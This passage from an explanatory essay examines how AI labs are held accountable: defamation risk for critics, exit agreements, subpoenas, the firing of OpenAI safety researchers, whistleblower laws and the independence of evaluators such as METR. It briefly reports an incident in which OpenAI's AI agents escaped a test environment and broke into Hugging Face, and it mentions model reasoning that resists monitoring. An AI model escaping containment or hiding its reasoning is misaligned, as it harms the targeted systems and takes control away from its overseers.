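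Investors also learned little from the statement. They had known about the February revision for nine months, and buyers had been considering the offering for more than a week. The main charge, that the company was racing to build self-improving AI first, would alarm a safety researcher, but it may have attracted some investors who hoped the company would win.

Anthropic warned investors that its safety position could hurt its business by bringing "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*). A lab can therefore have a reputation among some officials for being too cautious and among researchers for not being cautious enough, and the officials can do it more harm.

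Customers did not leave in any visible numbers either. Anthropic reported third-quarter revenue of $17.0 billion, more than 12 times the figure a year earlier. The number of customers who had spent at least $100,000 over the previous 12 months also rose more than twelvefold, to over 11,900. Sales might have grown even faster without the controversy, and Coxon resigned only three weeks before the quarter ended. But the February revision had been public for months, and this growth suggests that few large buyers stayed away because of it.

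If Anthropic has lost anything, it is more likely to have lost recruits. A researcher who cares about safety and has several job offers loses little by turning Anthropic down. Neither the share price nor the sales figures would show how many have done so.

### Complaints that leave no record

All these cases became public, which makes them a poor sample. Suppose a researcher at Tarn privately persuades a manager to keep the outside safety test. Tarn runs the test and nobody writes about it, so the most successful kind of criticism leaves no public record. If the manager ignores the researcher and the researcher gives up, there is no public record of that either.

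If people raised 100 concerns with Tarn in a year, ten became public, and Tarn changed its conduct after two of those ten, an outsider would conclude that criticism works 20% of the time. The true figure would also depend on how Tarn responded to the 90 concerns that stayed private.

| Private concerns Tarn acted on, out of 90 | Public concerns it acted on, out of 10 | Success rate outsiders see | True success rate |
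|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 20% | 2% |
| 18 | 2 | 20% | 20% |
| 45 | 2 | 20% | 47% |

The bias could run in either direction. People often go public because private persuasion has failed, so the public cases may be the ones in which a lab is most determined not to change course. Leike's posts and Coxon's resignation both fit that pattern. But journalists and historians also prefer stories in which something happened. People still cite the KAIST boycott because the university responded, and ignored open letters are much easier to forget.

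Labs' own accounts don't reliably show whether staff pressure caused a decision to delay a model. A lab may prefer to describe a delay its staff pushed for as its own idea, or it may take credit for listening to staff when it would have delayed the model anyway. When OpenAI halted its release in September, outsiders could not have told whether the decision followed weeks of argument or a routine test result.

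Researchers could improve the record by writing down concerns when they raise them, before they know how the lab will respond, and publishing the full list later. Outsiders could then count the concerns that labs resolved quietly as well as those they failed to resolve. Employees would need permission or legal protection to publish such a list, and managers might talk less frankly if they expected to appear in it.

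Investigators can recover part of this history. The Federal Trade Commission's subpoenas, for instance, could uncover messages from employees who objected before an incident, but they will not uncover conversations that nobody wrote down.

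## What speaking about a lab can cost

A researcher who accuses a lab of breaking a promise can end up in court. An employee who does so is more likely to lose their job, or shares worth more than the job. Both risks discourage people from reporting, which is the second of the five steps between a lab's conduct and any loss it suffers as a result. Nobody reported the test that Tarn skipped, so there was no chance of punishment.

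### How defamation law works

Defamation means damaging someone's reputation with a false statement. Lawyers call it libel when the statement is written and slander when it is spoken. In the United States, a person or company that sues generally has to prove four things:

- The speaker made a false statement of fact about them.
- At least one other person heard or read it.
- It harmed them, although courts presume harm from some accusations, such as a serious crime.
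- The speaker was at fault, which means at least careless about whether it was true.

A remark to one person over lunch can be enough for a defamation claim. Someone who repeats an accusation is normally as liable as the person who started it, and adding "I heard that" is no defence. Section 230, a US statute, makes an exception for people who host or share other people's words online.

A true statement is not defamatory, however much damage it does. An opinion is not defamatory either if nobody could prove it true or false, or if it rests on accurate facts the speaker has set out. But adding "in my opinion" doesn't turn an accusation into an opinion. The US Supreme Court explained in 1990 that a speaker who calls someone a liar "in my opinion" still implies that they know facts showing the person lied.

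Public figures have a harder time winning defamation suits. Under a line of cases that began with *New York Times v. Sullivan* in 1964, they must prove that the speaker knew the statement was false or seriously doubted it. This standard is called "actual malice", but it doesn't require spite. A famous lab suing over its safety record would probably count as a public figure, but an ordinary engineer there probably would not, and could win by showing that the speaker was careless.

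English law, which matters to a company like London-based Google DeepMind, has no such rule for public figures. It also makes the speaker prove that the statement was true, whereas in American cases about public issues the person suing usually has to prove it false. But since 2013, English claimants have had to show serious harm to their reputation, and a business has to show serious financial loss. Speakers also have a defence if they gave an honest opinion or reasonably believed that publishing the statement was in the public interest.

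A critic who would win a lawsuit may still be unable to afford it. Campaigners call suits meant to exhaust critics SLAPPs (strategic lawsuits against public participation). In California, a defendant can ask a judge to dismiss such a suit early. The request normally stops the expensive exchange of evidence, and the case continues only if the plaintiff shows a realistic chance of winning. A plaintiff who fails pays the critic's legal fees. Most US states have similar laws of varying strength, but there is no federal one. The protection the UK Parliament passed in 2023 covers only suits over speech about economic crime, so it would not help most people who criticise a lab's safety testing.

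### Three sentences about Tarn

Suppose a researcher has read Tarn's system card and has heard from one engineer that Tarn skipped its outside safety test. The table lists three things the researcher might write, from safest to riskiest. Tarn and Leo Marsh are invented.

| Sentence | In the United States | In England |
|---|---|---|
| "Tarn promised an outside test. Its system card doesn't mention one, and I think that's disgraceful." | Very safe if the card really doesn't mention a test | Also safe, as an honest opinion based on a true fact |
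| "I think Tarn skipped the test." | Some risk, because it implies inside knowledge, but Tarn would probably have to prove actual malice | Riskier, because the researcher may have to prove it, though Tarn must show serious financial loss |
| "Leo Marsh, Tarn's test manager, forged the test report." | Dangerous if false, because Marsh may need to prove only carelessness | Dangerous unless the researcher can prove it or show a reasonable public-interest belief |

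The engineer's story makes the second sentence easier to defend, since the researcher had some reason to believe it. But the researcher might have to name the engineer to show this. The engineer said only that Tarn had skipped a test, so the researcher has no evidence for the forgery or the culprit that the third sentence adds.

The safest sentence contains only information readers could have found in the system card, while the others, if true, would be new to them. A cautious researcher will therefore leave out the details most useful to others, and may replace a checkable claim with a vague expression of distrust.

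There is still a good case for the law. Gossip by definition takes place behind the target's back, so Marsh may stop getting interviews because of a false story he never hears and can't answer. The scientists who lost citations because of a former collaborator's misconduct were harmed in a similar way, although nobody had accused them. In the trust games, players faced no penalty for inventing stories about one another, and about a fifth of their messages were false. A speaker who might have to pay damages for a false accusation has a reason to check it first, which also gives listeners a reason to take signed accusations more seriously.

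This argument is much stronger for Marsh than for Tarn. A lab can publish its test records, brief journalists and reach more readers than its critic, but Marsh's employer may have rules that forbid him to say anything.

### Two warnings that brought legal threats

In October 2017, the writer Moira Donegan created an online spreadsheet called "Shitty Media Men", where women could anonymously warn one another about men in the media industry. She wanted a private version of the warnings that women already exchanged in conversation. The list spread much further than she had planned, and she took it offline after about 12 hours, by which time contributors had named about 70 men. The document included a note that it contained allegations and rumours and should be treated with caution.

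One anonymous entry accused the writer Stephen Elliott of rape. Elliott denied it, and in 2018 sued Donegan for at least $1.5 million. He also sued up to 30 unknown contributors, whom he planned to identify through records from Google.

In 2020, a federal judge refused to dismiss *Elliott v. Donegan*. She found that Elliott was not a public figure on this subject, so he did not have to prove actual malice. She also allowed him to look for evidence that Donegan had written some of the entry herself, in which case Section 230 would not protect Donegan. The two settled in 2023 without a court deciding whether the accusation was true, and Elliott said he had received a six-figure sum.

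The case discourages people from organising warnings, even when others write them. A researcher who sets up a shared document about AI labs could face years of litigation over a stranger's entry. But Elliott had a real grievance. He had no named accuser to answer and no specific event to disprove, and readers could not tell from the note at the top of the spreadsheet which entries were wrong.

In September 2023, Ben Pace published a post about Nonlinear, a small organisation that supported new AI safety projects. The post appeared on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers. Two former workers, whom Pace gave pseudonyms, had complained to him about their pay and how the founders had treated them. Shortly before he published, Nonlinear asked for another week to gather evidence against the workers' claims. Its co-founder Emerson Spartz threatened to sue Pace and his employer for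 libel if the post went up as it was.

Pace published anyway and told readers about the threat. In December, Nonlinear posted a long reply disputing most of the allegations, and forum members argued about whether Pace should have waited. There is no public record of a lawsuit.

Pace's critics had a point, because waiting a week would have done readers little harm and might have let him correct mistakes. His defenders replied that people who fear retaliation may stop cooperating if publication is repeatedly delayed. The threat failed, but Pace had unusual support because he worked for the organisation that ran the forum. His case is therefore weak evidence of what a student with no institution behind them would have done.

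### Why labs seldom need to sue

No leading AI lab is publicly known to have sued a researcher for defamation over a safety claim. Private threats may have silenced researchers without becoming public, but labs have good reasons to avoid court. If Tarn sued a critic for saying "I think Tarn skipped the test", the critic could demand the test records and question the managers under oath. The suit would also bring the accusation to people who had never heard it.

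The nearest example comes from X, the social network that later merged with xAI. In 2023, X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that had published research on hate speech on the site. X mainly accused the group of breaking its contract by collecting data improperly. A federal judge dismissed the suit in 2024, concluding that X wanted to punish the group for its speech. Researchers who test AI models also agree to companies' terms of service, so a company could have a contract claim against some of them even if everything they wrote was true.

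Contracts give a lab far more power over its own staff than it has over outsiders. An employee normally promises to keep the company's secrets, and can be liable for breaking that promise even if what they reveal is true. The employee may also own shares that are hard to sell without the company's cooperation, or depend on the company for a visa. Workers in the US on the common H-1B visa generally have up to 60 days after losing a job to find a new sponsor, change immigration status or leave.

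### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company. Those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. The agreement also barred people who signed from mentioning that it existed, so outsiders couldn't tell whether a former employee was silent because they had no criticism or because they had signed.

*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes how Daniel Kokotajlo, an OpenAI researcher who left in 2024, refused to sign an agreement with the company, although he thought this would cost him nearly $2 million in shares. Because he hadn't signed, he could talk about the agreement. That May, the journalist Kelsey Piper revealed its terms in Vox and then published company documents about them.

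OpenAI reversed its position within a week. Sam Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about the provision, though Piper's documents included papers with his signature that allowed the company to take back shares. OpenAI said it had never taken anyone's vested shares and never would. It removed the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and released most former employees from theirs.

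OpenAI's decision to give up the clause is one of the clearest successes for informal pressure on a lab. The documents left little room to dispute the facts, OpenAI's own staff had money at stake, and dropping the clause did not delay any product. Anthropic made a smaller change that summer after a forum user raised the issue. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, acknowledged that the company had put non-disparagement terms in its standard severance agreements, though it had never tied them to vested shares. He said Anthropic was removing the terms and would not enforce old ones against people with safety concerns.

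Confidentiality agreements were still in place in June 2024, when 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published the letter "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They described current and former staff as "among the few people who can hold [the companies] accountable to the public", according to the South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*. They asked the companies to support open criticism and stop retaliation, Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reported. All four signatories who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names.

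Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* pointed out that even this group accused OpenAI of recklessness without offering many details, and criticized the debate about AI safety for going nowhere. A promise of confidentiality can cause this lack of detail, because it lets people say they are worried but not describe the meeting or test that worried them. Readers then have trouble telling a well-founded warning from a general dislike of the company.

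### Subpoenas to nonprofit critics

In 2025, Elon Musk was suing to stop OpenAI's restructuring, and OpenAI used the lawsuit to demand documents from its critics. NBC News reported in October that the company had sent subpoenas to at least seven nonprofits. A subpoena is a legal order to hand over evidence, and people who are not part of a lawsuit can receive one.

Nathan Calvin of Encode said a sheriff's deputy had served him with a subpoena from OpenAI at home during dinner. OpenAI wanted his private messages about SB 53, which Encode had supported before it became law. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project said OpenAI had asked for what amounted to a list of every journalist, congressional office, former employee and member of the public with whom his group had discussed OpenAI's restructuring.

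OpenAI suspected that Musk was secretly funding or coordinating some of its opponents. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, argued that subpoenas were a normal part of litigation and pointed out that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's side. Asking who funds a campaign is reasonable when a competitor may be behind it. Calvin and Johnston denied that Musk funded their groups.

But OpenAI could have asked about Musk's money without asking for every contact. A former employee who had talked privately to Johnston now had to worry that OpenAI would see the conversation, so the subpoena could frighten sources even if Johnston handed over nothing. Johnston also said that insurers had refused to cover the Midas Project because of the dispute. Without insurance, a small group takes a much greater risk each time it publishes an accusation.

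Joshua Achiam, who led OpenAI's Mission Alignment team, wrote publicly that the subpoenas did not seem great. He prefaced the remark by saying that he might be risking his whole career. OpenAI disbanded the team four months later, but there is no evidence that his remark was the reason.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On October 1, 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired three members of its safety staff: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the July incident in which its AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI had also asked METR, the outside evaluator, to investigate, and Korbak was METR's technical contact. METR published its report in late August.

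OpenAI said the three researchers had mishandled sensitive information. In a fuller statement on October 9, quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), it said they had "violated clear policies" and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It did not say what information they had mishandled. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) adds that OpenAI described a pattern of misconduct and did not connect the firings to METR or the Hugging Face incident.

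The researchers gave their side in an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, deny having dealt with outsiders in ways their jobs did not allow. Their individual accounts differ:

- Korbak said that OpenAI told him, in a meeting and not in writing, that it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. The letter adds that OpenAI was still working out its policies during the investigation, and that he tried to follow them.
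- Wang said OpenAI's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She had received access for recruiting and later asked the IT department to remove it, which it failed to do. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she told the executive within minutes.
- Balesni had been negotiating with other companies on commitments to keep AI models' reasoning readable, so that people can monitor it. He said he had kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing documents. He believed OpenAI had fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

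They also denied leaking to The Information, which had reported on September 1 that OpenAI's Astra model used a technique that could make it harder to monitor. They said the article had damaged their efforts to limit such techniques.

More details came out later in October. Staff had used the messaging app Signal to talk to Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI checked the three employees' personal phones and found they had set messages in these chats to disappear. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* reports that the company suspected them of passing on model designs. The three say they never shared OpenAI's confidential information outside the company.

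OpenAI had some reason to be nervous about leaks. Police had recently arrested one of its engineers, whom they accused of bugging an executive meeting room, and a rival could learn a lot from a description of a new model. Disappearing messages also look bad in a leak investigation, although many people use them simply for privacy. They protect an honest employee in a data breach, but they also delete messages that could have cleared that employee.

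The public evidence isn't enough to tell who is right. OpenAI has described a kind of violation without giving an example that outsiders could check, while the researchers have given specific explanations that OpenAI has mostly not answered. The company may have legal reasons for saying so little, since a false accusation against a named former employee could be defamatory. Its motives could also have been mixed, since managers can sincerely believe that someone broke a rule and still enforce it more strictly because that person has been difficult.

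In an earlier case, in 2024, OpenAI fired the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner for an alleged leak. By his account, which thezvi discussed in *OpenAI #8*, he had removed sensitive material from a safety document and then shared it with outside researchers for feedback. OpenAI disputed his account. In both cases, a safety researcher's work involved talking to outside experts, and the employer decided afterwards that the talk had gone too far.

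That uncertainty may matter more to the remaining staff than OpenAI's motive. Korbak and colleagues wrote that if the company now punished conduct that had been normal a month earlier, "everyone at OpenAI is left guessing where the line is". Employees who don't know which conversations are allowed will probably avoid some that are allowed. The group also says that former colleagues have become afraid to speak. Its members have an obvious interest in the dispute, and nobody has published a survey that could test the claim. But one would expect such fear after a security guard walked a colleague out of the building for a reason the company wouldn't explain.

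The researchers asked OpenAI to publish clear rules for working with outside safety groups. They also asked it to honour Altman's September 12 promise to give independent evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. They worried that their dismissal would become an excuse to restrict METR. An evaluator can lose a well-informed contact through such a dismissal even if it keeps the formal access its work depends on.

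Politicians and campaigners reacted quickly. Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'* (2026) quoted a campaigner who contrasted Altman's calls for a slowdown with the firing of "the very people hired to keep us safe". On October 29, Representative Greg Casar and 19 other House Democrats asked Altman to promise not to fire employees who share safety information. They also asked what the three had shared and with whom, and whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising concerns. They gave him until November 13 to answer.

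In their letter, the lawmakers also cited New York Times reporting that two OpenAI employees had told executives months before the Hugging Face attack that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly replied that testing had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. OpenAI did not mention these warnings on August 31, when it answered Casar's earlier questions about the attack. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) concludes that labs alone still decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. That is a little too strong, since the warnings did reach the press, though only after the harm.

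### Whom whistleblower laws protect

Ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal conduct. This was little use to the signatories of the 2024 letter, because the dangers they feared weren't against the law. California's SB 53 partly fills the gap. It protects employees of frontier developers whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They must have reasonable cause to believe one of two things:

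- The developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk.
- The developer has broken SB 53, for example by ignoring its own safety framework.

The law also limits whom employees can tell. The table shows how it applies to employees who see Tarn skip a test that its safety framework requires.

| Who speaks, and to whom | Does SB 53 protect the speaker? |
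|---|---|
| A safety engineer tells the state attorney general or a federal authority | Yes |
| A safety engineer tells a manager, or a colleague on the safety staff with authority to investigate | Yes |
| A safety engineer tells METR, a journalist or a friend at another lab | No |
| An engineer with no safety duties tells the attorney general | No, but California's general whistleblower law covers reports of suspected lawbreaking |
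| A contractor tells the attorney general | Probably not, because the section covers employees |

The lab must not punish an employee for a protected disclosure or use a contract to forbid one. An employee who sues has to show that the disclosure contributed to the punishment. The lab then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same anyway for legitimate reasons. The largest developers must also set up an anonymous internal channel and give people who use it monthly updates.

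The researchers OpenAI fired would benefit from these rules only if they had made the right kind of disclosure. SB 53 probably covers at least Korbak and Balesni because they worked on safety, and telling an executive about a catastrophic danger could count as a protected disclosure. But the law does not protect conversations with METR or Greenblatt. It therefore protects formal complaints but not the informal talk through which researchers usually compare what they know.

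Even a covered employee may struggle to prove retaliation. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objections to a risky product launch. OpenAI said the firing was unrelated to her objections and accused her of discriminating against a male colleague, which she denied. Outsiders can't tell which account is true, and neither can her former colleagues as they decide whether to raise concerns themselves.

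In Congress, Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with support from both parties. The bill would protect employees and contractors across the industry, whatever their duties, who report a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security, even if nobody has broken a law. Courts could order a company to rehire them and pay twice their lost wages, and no employment contract could waive these rights. As in California, the bill would protect reports to officials or people inside the company, but not to the press.

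The proposal had still not become law in August 2026, when Sayidali and colleagues urged Congress to expand it. Until it becomes law, an employee outside California who worries about a legal but dangerous practice has much less protection.

### What silence can tell outsiders

Fear reduces how much outsiders hear about a lab and also skews it towards praise. Suppose that of 100 people at Tarn, 50 think its safety work is good and 50 are worried about it. All 50 satisfied employees say so when friends ask, because praising the lab is safe, but only five of the worried ones speak. An outsider who talks to everyone willing to talk will hear 50 favourable opinions and five unfavourable ones, and may conclude that more than 90% of the staff are satisfied.

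Complete silence is just as easy to misread. Suppose a researcher initially thinks there is a 20% chance that Tarn skipped its outside test. Five engineers know what happened, and none would accuse Tarn falsely, but the researcher hears nothing from any of them. The more likely each engineer would have been to speak up about a skipped test, the more their silence should reassure the researcher.

| Chance that each engineer would speak up | Chance of hearing nothing if Tarn skipped the test | Chance that Tarn skipped it, after hearing nothing |
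|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | Less than 1% |
| 20% | 33% | 8% |
| 5% | 77% | 16% |
| 0% | 100% | 20% |

Employees' silence is strong evidence that Tarn kept its promise if they feel free to talk, but if they are frightened, the researcher should remain almost as suspicious as before. The calculation also depends on the engineers deciding separately. A single well-publicised dismissal can frighten all five, which makes their silence even less informative.

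Some people in a frightened workforce still speak out, but they are an unusual group. Kokotajlo was prepared to lose a fortune, and Jacob Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares. Employees with children, debts or an insecure visa may have seen the same things but be unable to accept such a loss. People who speak out after leaving also know less each month about what the lab is doing.

Outsiders can interpret a person's silence better if they know what that person is free to say. OpenAI's secret exit agreements made it impossible for them to know this about its former staff. If a former employee can state publicly that no such agreement exists, and has no shares left to lose, outsiders have more reason to take silence as a sign that the person has no complaints.

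## Judges who depend on the labs they judge

Some people who judge AI labs have no reason to fear being sued or fired, but still have reasons to go easy on a lab. They may own its shares, need its permission to see its next model, or share a house with one of its engineers. A judge is captured when this kind of dependence has shaped their verdicts. Dependence is easy to find in AI, but capture is much harder to prove, because a dependent judge who approves of a lab may be right.

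### Money

Auditors can underreport violations when the companies they inspect choose and pay them. Industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. These auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but repeat measurements put the figure at 59%. Esther Duflo and three colleagues tested a new system on about half of 473 plants, picked at random. They assigned the auditors by lottery, paid them from a central fund and sent other people to repeat some of the measurements. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to pass a plant that had exceeded a limit, and the plants went on to pollute less.

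The repeat measurements exposed the false reports, and a similar check could work for safety reports. Two reviewers, only one of whom owned shares in Tarn, the invented lab, could read the same confidential evidence about it. If reviewers with shares kept reaching milder verdicts, or became harsher after they sold, money would be the likely reason.

Lab employees depend on the lab for their salaries, and many own shares, which they may keep after they leave. Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, put Anthropic's market value at about $1.76 trillion after its first day of trading and closer to $1 trillion nine days later. A fall to $1 trillion would cost someone who held $3 million of shares at the first-day value about $1.3 million. That person has a reason to delay a damaging story until after selling.

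Outside evaluators can avoid some of this dependence. METR is funded by donations, takes no money from AI companies and refuses gifts from employees of the leading labs. But it does accept large numbers of free tokens, meaning that labs let it run their models without paying. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that tokens are the labs' main product, so a gift of them is worth millions of dollars. METR can't pay its staff in tokens, but without the free ones it would have to buy tokens or do less research.

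Grants can also come from people who own part of a lab. Gyges points out that investors in Anthropic are the main funders of Coefficient Giving, a large donor to AI safety work. Coefficient Giving funded a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, and that programme gave METR $10 million. Gyges suspects that everyone expected the money to end up at METR, but admits having no proof. We can't conclude much about METR's verdicts from such an indirect link. It would be more worrying if grant-makers who own shares in a lab stopped funding groups after those groups criticised it.

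### Access

An evaluator needs models, data and interviews that only the lab can provide, and the lab can stop providing them. This can soften a verdict even if the evaluator has no selfish motive. Suppose METR thinks that a harsh sentence about Tarn would end METR's access. METR could sincerely conclude that the public would learn more from five mild reports than from a single harsh one.

Access also comes with secrecy. METR (2026) sorts sensitive information, including its relationships with labs, into six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know which developer's unreleased model they are studying, and they refer to it by a codename. This protects the lab's secrets and probably makes labs more willing to cooperate. But METR's staff have promised not to pass on things they hear that other researchers would like to know.

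Outsiders could check whether an evaluator softened its findings by comparing its first draft with the version it published after the lab had read it. They could also check whether labs invite their harshest evaluators back. Both checks require evaluators to publish their drafts and the terms of their access.

### Friends and former colleagues

Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff "have strong social ties to employees of AI companies". METR also works in Constellation, a shared research centre that hosts some lab staff. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would usually have to step aside.

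Friendship can change a judgement without anyone asking for a favour. A reviewer who knows Tarn's test manager may read an ambiguous sentence generously, or raise a problem privately and wait a few weeks before writing about it. The delay does some good if Tarn fixes the problem in that time, but otherwise customers have spent those weeks relying on a bad safeguard.

Comparing scores across labs can help detect this bias. Suppose reviewers with friends at Tarn give it seven out of ten, while other reviewers give it five, and both groups give a rival lab five. The two extra points might reflect favouritism. But the friends may also have told the reviewers something true that isn't in Tarn's documents, so the gap is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove bias.

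Some researchers criticise labs despite close ties. On September 28, Alan Chan and Sam Manning of the research institute GovAI published a paper whose co-authors included OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic. The next day, as Gioino reported, Chan told journalists that people couldn't completely trust labs to tell them about the safety of their models. But Chan was criticising the industry in general, which is easier than accusing a co-author's lab of breaking a promise.

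### Safety, pay and the choice of employer

Lab staff can end their dependence on a lab by leaving, and job candidates can avoid it by turning down offers. There is little data on how often they do this for safety reasons. SignalFire, an investment firm that tracks careers in technology, published some of the most widely quoted figures in 2025.

| Company | Staff still there after two years |
|---|---|
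| Anthropic | 80% |
| Google DeepMind | 78% |
| OpenAI | 67% |
| Meta | 64% |

SignalFire also found that engineers were eight times as likely to move from OpenAI to Anthropic as in the other direction. For Google DeepMind, the ratio was almost 11 to one. These ratios could reflect a preference for the lab with the best reputation for safety, or for a fast-growing company with many vacancies and shares that might soar.

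The bidding war for AI staff in 2025 doesn't help us tell those explanations apart either. Sam Altman said that June that Meta had offered some of OpenAI's staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Dario Amodei later said many people at Anthropic had turned Meta down. They may have done so on principle, but they also held shares in a company that investors had recently valued at $61.5 billion. At the 2026 offer price, Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion, so a $1 million stake would have grown to roughly $24 million, before allowing for the new shares issued in between.

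Resignations over safety attract attention out of proportion to their number. In *Why I Left Anthropic*, mrinank describes posting a farewell letter and being surprised by invitations to podcasts and news programmes. Fortune reported in September that departing staff were asking former colleagues to consider whether they wanted to keep working on the technology. It is unclear how many they persuaded. If 10% of a company's 5,000 employees left in a year and three of them published letters, those three would be fewer than 1% of the 500 who left. The other 497 might have left because of safety, money, family or their commute.

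Refusals are even harder to count, since candidates who turn down an interview rarely explain why. A survey could show researchers pairs of imaginary job offers in which pay and the lab's safety record vary at random. Their choices would show how much extra pay they would need to accept a worse record, although people may be more willing to turn down imaginary money than real money.

### METR's May review of Anthropic

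METR's 2026 work on Anthropic is the best available example of a judge that depends on the lab it judges. In May, METR (2026) reviewed part of a Risk Report that Anthropic had written in February. In it, Anthropic argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, and cited a survey of staff who used them.

METR thought the argument did not support the conclusion. The survey had too few respondents and its questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". Anthropic had also neglected the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do all the research itself. METR wrote that it would probably have rejected the conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but it accepted the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model.

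METR published two versions of this review, one based on the report as METR first received it and the other on corrections that Anthropic was expected to make. METR recommended the first version to readers and described the differences in an appendix. Readers can therefore check whether METR's criticism became milder between versions, and Anthropic could not remove the original criticism by fixing the report.

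### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR looked at the same subject much more closely that autumn. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment but received free tokens, which it used mostly to analyse the data. Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

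METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was very uncertain, and would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up.

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's account, but METR could say that Anthropic had done so and whether METR's findings depended on what was missing. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that the evaluators could share their main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said the information could help other developers speed up.

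That explanation is plausible, because a detailed account of how Anthropic accelerated its research would help any rival and could speed up the race. But the same redactions stop readers from checking METR's reasoning, and METR said that much of the hidden evidence had more than one plausible interpretation. A British parliamentary committee asked for the missing material in November. Pip White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on December 4 but accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work".

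METR went beyond what Anthropic had told the public. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of Anthropic's August Risk Report. In the public version, Anthropic reported that AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that the overall speed-up might plausibly have exceeded two.

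METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than the public version's "less than two". "Less than two" is true of 1.97, but a reader could equally have taken it to mean 1.2.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR also disagreed with Anthropic about the company's early warning threshold. METR agreed that Anthropic's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed that threshold.

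Several things about this episode are evidence against capture. METR publicly criticised a lab on which it depends for access, and told readers how much it could not show them. It published on November 5, two weeks before Anthropic's shares began trading, when an evaluator anxious to please could easily have found a reason to wait. The timing may have been less awkward for Anthropic than it looks, since some investors may have welcomed the news that the company was accelerating. A fully independent critic, without METR's access, could not have found the gap between the public and private reports.

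METR faulted Anthropic's arguments in both reviews but still endorsed its conclusion that the risk was low. METR may have been right about the risk, but a sceptic can object that such criticism embarrasses a lab only slightly and lets it carry on. The harder test will come when an evaluator thinks a lab should stop something profitable and the lab disagrees.

Most people will also hear only the verdict. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) called METR "an independent monitoring group". If thousands of readers adopt METR's opinion, they share its mistakes too, just as everyone who consulted the common source in the gossip models shared that source's mistakes.

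Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, had proposed a stricter standard in September. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can, so that outside scientists can form their own views and recognise evaluators who are too friendly to labs. Cotra thought METR's report on the Hugging Face attack came fairly close, because a careful reader could interpret it about as well as its writers could. The November assessment of Anthropic fell well short of the standard. METR produced both, so the difference lay in the subject and in what the lab would let METR publish.

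### Evaluators with desks at the lab

On October 15, while METR's assessment was under way, Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. The terms in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) let METR publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic said that evaluators need expertise and independence, and should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and the consulting firm Accenture, and was in early talks with Hugging Face.

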